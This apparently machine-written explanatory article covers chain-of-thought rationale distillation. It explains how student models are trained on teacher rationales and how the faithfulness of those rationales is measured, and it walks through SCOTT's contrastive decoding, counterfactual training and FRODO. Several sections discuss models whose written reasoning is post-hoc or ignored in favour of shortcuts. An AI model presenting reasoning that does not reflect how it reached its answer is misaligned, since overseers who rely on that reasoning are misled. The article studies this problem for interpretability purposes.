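# Chain-of-Thought Rationales as Distillation Targets: Whether They Are Faithful and Whether Students Ignore Them

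## Training small models on written reasoning, and what it means for that reasoning to be faithful

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to answer hard questions more accurately when they write out some working before the answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale. Rationale distillation means training a small model, the student, on answers and on rationales written by a larger model, the teacher.

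Researchers train small models on written reasoning mostly because large models are expensive to run. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, note that serving a single model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes at least 350 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. Small models are cheap to run, but asking them to reason step by step does little for them, so researchers train them to do it. Asking even lowered accuracy in models below about ten billion parameters, according to the earlier experiments that Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) took as their starting point in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*.

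A student model trained this way writes reasoning that resembles its teacher's. This resemblance doesn't show whether the student uses the reasoning to reach its answers or reaches them some other way and writes the reasoning alongside.

### How the training works

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the standard procedure in two stages. It starts from questions $x$ with known answers $y$. For each question, the teacher writes a rationale $r$ and its own answer, and the developers keep the example only if that answer equals $y$. The kept examples form the set $K$.

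This method, called answer filtering, checks only the end of the text. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) warned early on, in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, that a right answer does not ensure a right rationale, especially in multiple-choice questions.

In the second stage the developers fine-tune the student, which means that they continue the training of an existing model on the new data. They adjust its parameters to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

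$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x, r, y) \in K} \log P(r, y \mid x)$$

Here $P(r, y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's rationale and answer, given the question, and the sum runs over all the kept examples. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of the whole text is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

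$$-\log P(r, y \mid x) = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the rationale and answer taken together, and $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The preceding tokens always come from the teacher's text, so during this training the student never has to continue from a mistake of its own.

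The summed loss gives no extra weight to the answer, which may be one token after several hundred. The student also has the question as input when it predicts that token, and nothing forces it to use the rationale. If the question's wording is enough to predict the answer, the student can bring the answer's share of the loss close to zero while ignoring the rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, call this a reasoning shortcut and trace it to correlations between questions and answers that earlier work had found in several reasoning datasets.

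An older form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full probabilities over possible next tokens, which carry more information than a single sampled text. Kajitsuka and colleagues give practical reasons why most work on rationales trains on sampled text instead: companies that sell access to a model often withhold its probabilities, and different model families split text into tokens differently.

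### Three arrangements, and where the rationale can matter

The loss above uses the rationale-first arrangement, in which the student writes a rationale from the question, $P(r \mid x)$, and then answers given both the question and the rationale, $P(y \mid x, r)$. In the answer-first arrangement, the student answers from the question alone, $P(y \mid x)$, and then writes a rationale for its answer, $P(r \mid x, y)$.

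Hsieh and colleagues use neither order. They treat answering and explaining as two separate tasks for one model. A prefix on the input, [label] or [rationale], selects the task, and the training loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ measures errors in predicting the answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$ measures errors in predicting the teacher's rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale loss. After training, a user can ask for only the answer, so the student uses no compute on a rationale. Hsieh and colleagues considered giving the student the rationale as an input, but rejected this because the large model would still be needed to write a rationale for every new question.

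The rationale can affect the answer only when the student writes the rationale first. Wang and colleagues choose this order for that reason. When the answer comes first, or comes from a separate task, the rationale plays no part in the decision. Training on rationales may still change the student's parameters, and through them its answers, which is what Hsieh and colleagues wanted. But the rationale given with a particular answer did not help produce it, and deleting it would not change the answer. Answer-first training nonetheless gives some students better accuracy. Rationale-first training makes it possible for the answer to depend on the rationale but does not ensure it, because the student can still go straight from the question to the answer and ignore the rationale.

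### Origins and present practice

Before large models served as teachers, people had to write the explanations used for training, which was expensive. In late 2022, several groups had a model write them instead. Ho and colleagues prompted versions of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, to think step by step, kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned students as small as 0.3 billion parameters on them. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, their 6.7-billion-parameter student reached 33%, against 15% for the same model trained on answers alone. Sampling many different rationales for each question raised this to 53%. But on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the rationale-trained student scored 57%, against 76% for the answer-only one. Magister and colleagues used the 540-billion-parameter PaLM as teacher and the 11-billion-parameter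 T5 XXL as student, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 8.11% to 21.99%. Hsieh and colleagues followed with their two-task method in 2023.

The rationales of that period ran to a few sentences. Developers now train students on far longer ones, written by models that reinforcement learning (training by reward) has pushed towards extended reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a model, built by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, and the students trained from it. For the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on the reasoning itself. To build a supervised dataset from a later checkpoint, the developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. They also removed rationales with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because these were hard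 to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and factual questions. The combined set averages about 5,355 tokens per example, and its mathematical examples average about 6,094. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on data of this kind. The filters selected for correct answers and readable text, but they did not test whether the reasoning produced the answer.

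The practice spread quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys projects that tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's students, typically by training on maths or coding problems, each with one or more checked rationales from DeepSeek-R1. One reason for the interest is that DeepSeek-AI reported that the students did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning (relayed in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

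On-policy distillation replaces the fixed text with the student's own responses, which the teacher scores token by token, so the student learns from situations it actually encounters. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study both this method and answer-filtered rationale training. They ask whether a student that learns the teacher's way of reasoning under either method also learns to depend on the evidence as the teacher does.

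### Faithful, consistent, valid, useful

Suppose a student is asked how many books are left when a library with 4 shelves of 12 books each lends out 9. The student correctly answers, "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 9 = 39, so 39."

This rationale is *valid*, because each step is true and follows from the problem, and *consistent*, because it supports the answer. A reader can check both from the text, but not whether the rationale is *faithful*. A rationale is faithful if the answer depends on it, so that a different rationale would lead to a different answer. Suppose someone changes the 48 to 50 and lets the student finish. If the student now answers 41, the answer came through the rationale. If it still answers 39, it probably didn't use the rationale, even though the original was valid and consistent, and got 39 from somewhere else, perhaps from the many shelf problems in its training data.

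Suppose the student instead writes "4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 9 = 37, so 37." The rationale is invalid, but it is consistent with the answer and may well be faithful, since 37 follows from the false product. In "4 × 12 = 47, and 47 − 9 = 39, so 39," two errors cancel out, so the invalid rationale would pass a filter that checks only the final answer. "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 9 = 39, so 37" has valid steps but is inconsistent with its answer. A rationale can also be faithful without being consistent. If a student always answered yes-or-no questions with the opposite of what its rationale supported, its answers would depend completely on the rationale but never agree with it.

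Being *useful* for accuracy is a property of a set of rationales more than of any single one. A set is useful if students trained on it answer more new questions correctly than students trained on answers alone. The library rationale might teach a two-task student that shelves times books gives the total, and the student would then benefit even though it writes only "39". The rationale might also be valid but not useful, if the student could already do such sums. Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect something similar in recent students, whose maths scores often fell after training on rationales.

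The definition of faithfulness by dependence is narrower than the usual one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the system reached it. That may be worse for the judge than no explanation. Dependence is only part of their definition, since an answer could depend on a rationale's wording but not its content, but it is the part experimenters can test by changing the text. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and someone will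 always find a counterexample to a claim of perfect faithfulness. A graded measure would distinguish a student that follows its rationale on 80% of questions from one that does so on 20%.

It also matters whose computation the rationale is supposed to record. Magister and colleagues gave PaLM the correct answer before it wrote its rationale. Its output reached the right answer on 79.37% of the GSM8K problems with this help and 59.98% without it. From a sample of the differences, they concluded that most of the benefit came from repaired steps and not from copied answers. This supports the validity of the text, but it doesn't show that the text records PaLM's own route to the answer, since PaLM had not found the answer unaided on about two problems in five. Wang and colleagues also give their teacher the answer, whereas the teachers of Ho and colleagues had to work from the question. In *Leakage-Adjusted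 Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call it *reasoning* when a model explains from the input alone and *rationalizing* when it explains with a given answer in view.

A teacher's faithfulness does not determine whether its student is faithful. If the teacher wrote its rationale after choosing the answer, the student can still be faithful, because it learns to write the rationale before it has the answer and may come to rely on those steps. Conversely, a teacher may work through its rationale to reach the answer, while its student copies the words but uses a shortcut to answer.

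### How researchers measure these properties

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the verdicts can change with the task and the model. They can also change with the grader. In one common test, researchers add a hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the rationale acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases from such a test gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

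**The simulatability score.** This score, LAS for short, measures how much a rationale helps a separate model, the simulator, predict the student's answer. The simulator makes one prediction from the question alone and another from the question and the rationale, and the score is the gain in accuracy. A prediction is correct if it matches the student's answer, even when the student is wrong. If the simulator is correct on 70 of 100 items with the rationale and 55 without it, the score is 15 points. Subtracting the accuracy without the rationale avoids crediting the rationale for the many answers a simulator can guess from the question.

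A rationale that merely states the answer does very well on this measure. If every rationale read "The answer is 39", or whatever the student had said, the simulator would be right every time and the score would be 45 points, the most the example allows. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. Their correction has the simulator make one more prediction, from the rationale alone. If that prediction is right, the item goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the nonleaking group. They work out the gain inside each group and take the plain average:

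$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

where $\text{LAS}_0$ is the gain among the nonleaking items and $\text{LAS}_1$ the gain among the leaking ones. Say that 60 of the 100 items leak, and that on these the simulator is right 60 times with the rationale and 39 without, a gain of 35 points. On the other 40 it is right 10 times with the rationale and 16 without, a loss of 15 points. The totals are still 70 and 55, but the corrected score is 10.

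The correction stops easy leaks from dominating the average, but it still rewards them within the leaking group, and the score can depend heavily on a few items. Hase and colleagues estimate that even human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, so about 3% of the items in the second dataset would determine half the score. They do not consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation will often give the answer away.

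With or without the correction, the score measures consistency, meaning whether the rationale points towards the student's answer. An answer-first student, which writes its rationale to fit an answer it has already given, can score highly even though the rationale did not influence that answer. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the plain difference, with no adjustment for leakage, as their measure of a student's faithfulness. When they apply the same formula to the teacher, with the correct answer as the thing to predict, they call the result consistency, which is the better name for both.

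To test whether a model's answer depends on its rationale, experimenters have to intervene, for example by editing the rationale. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) have one model insert a mistake into a single sentence of a rationale. The model under test then continues from the altered sentence and gives an answer. If the answer changes, the model is probably not ignoring its rationale. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the rationale or may have noticed the error and corrected it later. Replacing the whole rationale with one that supports a different answer leaves less room for such corrections.

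Lanham and colleagues use two other edits to test for other kinds of unfaithfulness. In one, a model rewords the rationale, to check whether the useful information is in the phrasing rather than the content. The other replaces the rationale with rows of dots, to check whether the extra computation from extra tokens is enough to raise accuracy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adapts the dots to score single examples. It replaces the whole rationale with one "..." and scores the example 1 for faithfulness if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. It applies this test to rationales that had already failed a hint test because they did not mention the hint, so a rationale can fail one test and pass the other.

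**Asking for the answer early.** Lanham and colleagues also cut the rationale off after zero, one, two or more sentences, ask for the answer each time, and record how often it matches the final one. If the library student already answers 39 with none of the rationale written, the rationale did not change its answer and counts as post-hoc, meaning it came after the answer was settled. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applies this test to fine-tuned models, example by example.

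This also tests dependence, and Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can still be unfaithful. On easy questions, a student that can find the answer without written working will give the same answer with or without it, even if the working is faithful. Long rationales complicate the test further because they can include checks. In one of DeepSeek-AI's training examples, the model finds that $n = 12$ and then verifies it. Cutting the rationale just before the verification would leave the answer unchanged, so the test would count the verification as unused, even though a check that finds no error should not change the answer.

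**Checking the steps.** A person, a program or another model tests the rationale's validity by checking whether each step is true and follows from the steps before it. This would catch the two cancelling errors in the library example, which an answer filter misses. For arithmetic, a calculator can do much of the checking. Magister and colleagues used one to recompute each equation in their student's output and carry the corrected value forward. That raised GSM8K accuracy from 21.99% to 38.21%, so many of the student's wrong answers came from arithmetic errors in a workable plan. Step checks can also guide training. Young cites work on mathematics in which supervising individual steps did better than supervising outcomes. But a step checker looks only at the text, so it would give a rationale the same marks whether the student had followed it or ignored it.

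A fair comparison of accuracy is enough to measure usefulness, but studies do not always make one. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that earlier work on choosing a teacher had compared students with each other after training but had left out the same students' scores before training.

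## The view that students can be trained to follow sound rationales

In ordinary rationale-first training, a student is not penalized for ignoring its rationale. Wang and colleagues proposed SCOTT, a distillation method that adds this penalty by using counterfactual rationales. The teacher writes an argument for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer when it reads the argument. Amazon, where Wang did the work as an intern, reports that the paper won one of 39 outstanding-paper awards at a conference that accepted 1,074 papers.

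According to this view, students ignore rationales for reasons developers can fix. Many teacher rationales don't support the answers that follow them, so a student gains little by using them. Many questions also contain clues that let the student predict the answer without the rationale. If developers remove both problems, the rationale should become the best available guide to the answer, and ordinary training should teach the student to use it. A user who spotted a false step could then correct it and get a better answer, which isn't possible when the student ignores its rationale.

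Wang and colleagues first examined 100 random rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that don't state the reasoning steps they require. They found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. To explain why a Bengal cat could not survive on pancakes alone, GPT-3 merely repeated that it could not. To explain why aloe sometimes comes enclosed in petroleum-derived products, it wrote that aloe is a plant, that plants consist of cells, and so on down to atoms. A student trained on such data can learn that the rationale has little to do with the answer.

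Students could still learn shortcuts even if every rationale were good. Amazon Science gives the example of a model that answers any "who" question with the first proper name in the source document, an answer that is right surprisingly often. SCOTT therefore changes both how the teacher writes rationales, through contrastive decoding, and how the student trains, through counterfactual rationales.

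### Contrastive decoding

Wang and colleagues prompt the teacher with a few worked examples, each containing a question, its correct answer and an explanation written by a person, followed by a new question and its correct answer. The teacher then generates an explanation for the new answer, which serves as the rationale. Under greedy decoding, the usual method, the teacher picks the most probable token at every step. This often produces text that would be about as plausible after any answer. In one example, the question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The greedy rationale is that the back is part of the body and not a fruit, so the person would not enjoy it.

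Contrastive decoding favours tokens that become more likely because of the answer. The technique comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, who wanted better stories and articles. They ran a large model and a small one side by side and chose tokens that the large model favoured more strongly, since repetitive and incoherent text is even more common in small models. Wang and colleagues instead run one teacher twice, once with the correct answer $a^*$ in the prompt and once with a replacement $a'$, which is either a wrong answer or an empty string. For each candidate token $t_i$ they compute how much the correct answer raises its probability:

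$$G(t_i \mid a^*) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}$$

Here $p$ stands for the worked examples, $q$ for the question and $t_{<i}$ for the rationale so far. Choosing by $G$ alone could give odd text, so they combine it with the token's ordinary probability. Writing $P$ for the probability with the correct answer and $P'$ for the probability with the replacement, the combined score is

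$$S = \log P + G = \log \frac{P^2}{P'}$$

The formula printed in the paper adds $P$ itself instead of its logarithm. The paper's code, *consistent CoT distillation*, computes $\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P'$, which is half of $S$ and so ranks the tokens in the same order.

Suppose the teacher is choosing among these three tokens, with natural logarithms:

| Token | $P$ (correct answer) | $P'$ (wrong answer) | $P^2/P'$ | $S$ |
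|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | −1.14 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 10 | 2.30 |

Greedy decoding picks A, but A is nearly as likely after the wrong answer as after the right one, so it does little to support the right answer. B is ten times as likely after the right answer as after the wrong one, and its combined score is higher than A's.

C has the highest contrast even though the teacher would write it only once in a thousand times, because the wrong answer makes it ten thousand times rarer still. Li and colleagues met this problem in their own setting, where the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had the greatest contrast despite a probability of about three in a billion under the large model. They therefore discard any token whose probability is below a tenth of the most probable token's. In the table, that cutoff would be 0.03, which removes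 C and keeps B.

Wang and colleagues do not describe a cut-off, and their code has none. It selects from the entire vocabulary, and its only safeguard is that generation stops when the teacher's most probable token is the one that ends the rationale. The $\log P$ term gives some protection. With it, "NetMessage" would score about −9, below both A and B, whereas under the formula as printed it would score about 10.5, well above both. A token as rare as C can still be selected, but only if the contrast is enormous.

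SCOTT's lack of a cut-off seems to have done little harm in practice. Human graders judged 97% of the contrastive rationales grammatical, against 99% of the greedy ones. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tests whether the gains credited to contrastive decoding, in models that handle images as well as text, really come from the cut-off. Because SCOTT doesn't use one, its gains cannot come from it.

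Three people rated a sample of 100 rationales for StrategyQA. They judged that 48% of the rationales from greedy decoding supported the answer, compared with 58% when the contrast was with an empty answer and 63% when it was with a wrong one. The share that added new information was 65% with greedy decoding, 77% with the empty-answer contrast and 82% with the wrong-answer contrast. Agreement among the graders was only fair, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a sample this size, the five-point difference in support between the two contrasts could easily be noise, but the wrong-answer contrast's fifteen-point gain over greedy decoding is less likely to be.

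Even so, 37% of the best rationales failed to support the answer, the same share as for GPT-3's rationales in the original diagnosis. The comparison is rough because the teacher in the main experiments was a different and much smaller model, but it suggests that contrastive decoding compensated for a weak teacher more than it solved the problem.

The graders also did not rate whether the rationales were true. One highly rated example argues that a dozen pickles would be bad for hypertension because the recommended daily sodium intake is 2,400 mg and the pickles contain about 0.5 g (500 mg). That is well under the recommended intake, so the figures count against the conclusion.

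Wang and colleagues also scored the teachers' rationales by how much they helped a separate model predict the correct answer. Rationales produced with the wrong-answer contrast scored higher than both greedily decoded rationales and human explanations on all four datasets. Against greedy decoding, for instance, the scores in an earlier version of the paper were 21.1 points to 12.4 on CommonSenseQA and 33.0 to 26.0 on StrategyQA.

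These gains come partly from the method itself. Contrastive decoding favours the tokens that most distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, and these are often the words of the answer. Wang and colleagues' score does not correct for this leakage, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The best evidence that the gain is not all leakage is that human graders, who should not have been satisfied by a bare restatement, ranked the three methods in the same order. Greedy rationales also tend to end by restating the answer, as the strawberry example does, so leakage can't easily account for the whole difference.

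A more serious concern is that SCOTT's teacher model is given the answer before it generates a rationale, so the rationale may not resemble the steps anyone would take to find that answer.

Wang and colleagues can reply that they need only the student to be faithful, not the teacher. Later evidence partly supports this. In *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal judgments, the teacher also saw the correct judgment. When the prompt did not forbid it, the teacher reasoned backward from the verdict. When the prompt forced the teacher to reason forward from the case, its students predicted sentences better and responded more consistently to changes in the facts. The teacher knew the verdict under both prompts, so this knowledge did not by itself make the rationales useless, but the direction of the reasoning mattered. Showing teachers the answer has remained common. *Beyond Answers*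 (2024), which uses several teachers, gives each of them the correct answer to keep the rationales valid.

### Training on rationales for wrong answers

Better rationales give the student a reason to use them, but it can still ignore them and answer from the question alone. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues have the teacher explain a wrong answer as if it were right. They flip the answer to a yes-or-no question and pick a wrong option at random for a multiple-choice question. The teacher again uses contrastive decoding, with the two answers swapped so that the rationale supports the wrong one.

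Their example asks whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. In the ordinary training text, the wildcat is not a predator of the jackrabbit, so the answer is no. In the counterfactual text it is a predator and a threat, so the answer is yes. The student trains on both, and on the second its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

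where $r'$ is the counterfactual rationale and $a'$ the wrong answer it supports. The sum runs over the answer tokens only. The student reads the false rationale as though it had just written it, and training adjusts only what it writes next. If the sum included the rationale, the student would also learn to write falsehoods about wildcats.

Training now penalizes a student that relies on the question alone. Suppose it gives "no" a probability of 0.95 on the jackrabbit question regardless of the rationale. Its answer adds about 0.05 to the loss on the ordinary example, but about 3.0 on the counterfactual one, where the target is "yes" and the student gives it only 0.05. Raising the probability of "yes" on both examples would reduce the loss on the counterfactual one but increase it on the ordinary one. The student can do well on both only if its answer depends on something other than the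 question.

The rationale is supposed to determine the student's answer, but SCOTT supplies another cue. Wang and colleagues put the label [Factual] or [Counterfactual] at the start of both the student's input and its output. Amazon Science explains that the student may see the same question several times with different answers, and that the labels prevent confusion about the task. After training, the student always runs with the [Factual] label.

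On a dataset with only two possible answers, this creates a new shortcut. The student can answer from the question and then flip the answer whenever the label is [Counterfactual], which satisfies both losses without using either rationale. Two of SCOTT's four datasets have only two answers. The shortcut fails on the others because the label doesn't reveal which of the four or seven wrong options to choose. Even there, a student could in principle follow rationales under one label and take shortcuts under the other. The experiments bear on whether it did so, and their results are more favourable to SCOTT than the design alone would suggest.

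Wang and colleagues describe no check that the counterfactual rationales support their wrong answers. If over a third of the rationales for right answers didn't support them, the rationales for wrong answers probably did no better, and each failure trains the student to give an answer that its rationale doesn't support. For a similar reason, *COFFEQA* (2026), which applies the counterfactual idea to source documents instead of rationales, checks its generated texts before training on them.

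The other weakness is that the loss trains only the step from rationale to answer. The counterfactual text about the jackrabbit ends by calling the wildcat a threat, which leaves the student little to work out. A student could use a shortcut to choose its conclusion, write plausible sentences before it, and copy the answer from its own last line. It would pass a test of dependence, because changing the rationale would change the answer, even though the stated reasons played no part in choosing the conclusion. A defender can reply that this is still progress, because the answer now comes from text that a person can read and change. Writing the rationale as a program goes further, because a computer then works out the answer from the steps.

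### What the trained students did

Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, as the teacher. Contrastive decoding needs the probability of every token, so they had to run the teacher themselves. The students were T5 models with 3 billion parameters. The four datasets were CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question; StrategyQA; CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims about particular people, places and things; and QASC, which has eight options per question and requires combining facts. Each result is an average over five training runs.

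The table gives each model's simulatability score, then its accuracy, both from the earlier version of the paper. The first row is the untrained teacher, prompted to reason before answering.

| Rationales used in training | CommonSenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted teacher) | 11.7 / 38.4 | 1.1 / 55.3 | 7.6 / 67.7 | 32.0 / 32.6 |
| Human | 8.7 / 75.7 | 3.4 / 63.6 | 14.0 / 81.4 | 43.8 / 68.6 |
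| Greedy | 10.6 / 75.2 | 19.4 / 61.5 | 16.2 / 79.9 | 41.4 / 65.0 |
| Greedy, with counterfactual | 15.2 / 75.0 | 25.6 / 60.7 | 16.0 / 79.7 | 39.9 / 63.7 |
| Contrastive (wrong answer) | 16.0 / 75.3 | 20.8 / 60.6 | 17.5 / 80.2 | 42.7 / 64.0 |
| Contrastive, with counterfactual | 17.9 / 75.4 | 29.4 / 60.8 | 21.9 / 78.5 | 45.3 / 63.5 |

The full method has the highest score in the table on every dataset, between 3.9 and 10 points above plain greedy distillation. But counterfactual training does not help with every teacher. It slightly lowered the scores on CREAK and QASC when added to greedy rationales. This fits the worry about unchecked rationales, since greedy rationales are the least likely to support the answer the student has to give.

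Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy of all the distilled students as comparable. That is fair for the full method and greedy distillation, since the full method ranges from 0.2 points better to 1.5 points worse. (Amazon Science says the full method was slightly more accurate on average, but the values above put it about 0.9 points lower.) The full method trails the student trained on human rationales by more, with a gap of up to 5.1 points on QASC. Wang and colleagues suspect that the student trained on human rationales does better because it exploits shortcuts, which may well be right. If so, a student that avoids shortcuts will probably lose some accuracy on these tests, because the test questions also contain the correlations that make shortcuts work, even if it would do better on questions without them.

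The simulatability scores measure only whether the rationales are consistent with the answers. Two further experiments are more important because Wang and colleagues changed the rationale and tested how this affected the answer.

Wang and colleagues replaced a random half of the tokens in each of the student's rationales and had the student answer again. On CommonSenseQA, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the student trained on human rationales, 12.3 for the one trained on greedily decoded rationales, 21.3 for the one trained on contrastively decoded rationales and 61.0 for the one trained with the full method. On CREAK, the same four students lost 2.5, 7.7, 9.9 and 17.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the student trained on human rationales largely ignores its rationales and that counterfactual training makes a student depend on them more.

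They also replaced each student's rationale with one written for the correct answer. A person wrote the replacements for the human-trained student, and the teacher wrote the rest. Gains on CommonSenseQA ranged from 22.8 points for the human-trained student to 24.6 for the full method, and on CREAK from 11.8 to 20.1.

Adding these changes to the students' ordinary accuracy on CommonSenseQA gives a rather different picture from the one in the paper:

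| Rationales used in training | Own rationale | Half scrambled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.7 | 74.6 | 98.5 |
| Greedy | 75.2 | 62.9 | 98.9 |
| Contrastive (wrong answer) | 75.3 | 54.0 | 99.5 |
| Contrastive, with counterfactual | 75.4 | 14.4 | 100.0 |

The fully trained student scored 14.4% after its rationales were scrambled, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Losing the information in the rationale can't explain a score below chance. The released code replaces tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary and counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the correct option, so the student may have written something that wasn't an option. In that case, the 61-point drop partly measures how much strange text disrupts the student's output. The test would also mark a student as unfaithful if it ignored a garbled rationale and answered from the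 question, even though that would be more sensible.

Scrambling its rationales barely affects the human-trained student, but a corrected rationale raises its accuracy to 98.5%, so it can't be ignoring what it reads. More likely, its own rationales add little to what it gets from the question, while a clear rationale for a different answer is enough to make it switch. The same explanation probably fits the other students. They all followed the corrected rationales almost perfectly, even without counterfactual training. Adding that training raised the contrastive student's gain by only 0.4 points on CommonSenseQA and 1.5 on CREAK.

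The near-perfect scores also suggest leakage. The writers of the corrected rationales knew the answer and often named it, so a student could reach 100% by picking the option the text mentions. In their defence, Wang and colleagues wanted a student whose answers people could control by editing its rationale, and copying from the rationale still counts as depending on it. Their results are good evidence of that control, but weaker evidence that the student reasons through the steps.

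According to the code, both experiments ran under [Factual], the label the student uses in ordinary operation. Counterfactual training greatly increased the effect of scrambling there, so whatever the student learned was not confined to the [Counterfactual] mode. The increase on CREAK is particularly useful evidence, because a student that had only learned to flip its answer under [Counterfactual] would not have shown it. But neither experiment gives the student a fluent argument for a wrong answer under [Factual]. The corrected rationales support an answer that the question may also suggest. An argument against that answer would better test whether the student follows the rationale or the shortcut, because the two would conflict.

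Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CommonSenseQA-style training with T5 students of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger students were more accurate but had lower simulatability scores. They suggest that a larger model knows more and can answer more questions without its rationale. If so, the problem grows as students improve, though their method kept its advantage over the baselines at each size. The measure may also contribute to the lower scores, because it subtracts what the simulator can predict from the question alone. A more accurate student may be easier to predict from the question, which leaves less for the rationale to add.

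### Later uses of counterfactual rationales

The most direct development of this view is FRODO, which Paul, West and colleagues (2024) present in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They tested whether models depend on rationales by using fluent text instead of scrambled tokens. GPT-4 first altered a question, for example from whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan to whether he is similar to Neptune. The researchers then gave a model the original question with the rationale for the altered one. The average drop in accuracy, which they call the indirect effect, measures how much the model relies on the rationale. They measured the direct effect, which is how much the model relies on the question, by changing the question and keeping the original rationale.

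Across twelve models, the results varied widely with the task. On the maths problems of GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0, so it relied almost entirely on the rationale. GPT-4, the more capable model, had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0. Overall, GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when the rationale changed. Paul and colleagues note that on some tasks the indirect effect shrank as models became more capable. This matches what Wang and colleagues saw in larger students, and it does not depend on a simulator. But this test also has a flaw, because a model that keeps its answer may have noticed that the rationale doesn't fit the question, as when a rationale about Neptune is given for a question about Vulcan.

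FRODO then splits the student into two small models, one that writes the rationale and one that reads the question and rationale and answers. The writer trains on pairs of rationales from GPT-3 and learns to prefer the correct one to one that is counterfactual or irrelevant. This trains the step from question to rationale, which SCOTT's counterfactual loss does not address. The answering model trains on an ordinary loss, a counterfactual loss much like SCOTT's, and a ranking loss meant to make it score the correct answer higher with the correct rationale than with the counterfactual one. As Paul and colleagues write them, these losses depend only on the question and rationale, with no mode label, so a student cannot satisfy them by flipping its answer in response to the label.

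On four question sets, FRODO was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than standard fine-tuning or rationale distillation. It improved by 4.5% on the test with counterfactual rationales and by 2.6% on questions from datasets it had not trained on. The gains are modest, but the last one, which SCOTT's experiments could not show, fits the theory that a student that relies less on the correlations in one dataset should do better when they are absent.

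Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, come closer to an independent replication of SCOTT's student training. They used a different teacher, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with T5 students of 220 and 770 million parameters, and compared counterfactual training with the two-task method of Hsieh and colleagues and with a combination of the two. They questioned whether an automatic simulator was reliable enough, so they had 117 people rate the explanations instead. The two-task method did well on accuracy. The highest-rated explanations came from a student given the combined training on rationales that the teacher had first criticised and revised. Counterfactual rationales may therefore help a student write explanations that people like. But people's ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and half of the combined training treats explaining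 as a separate task, in which the explanation can't affect the answer.

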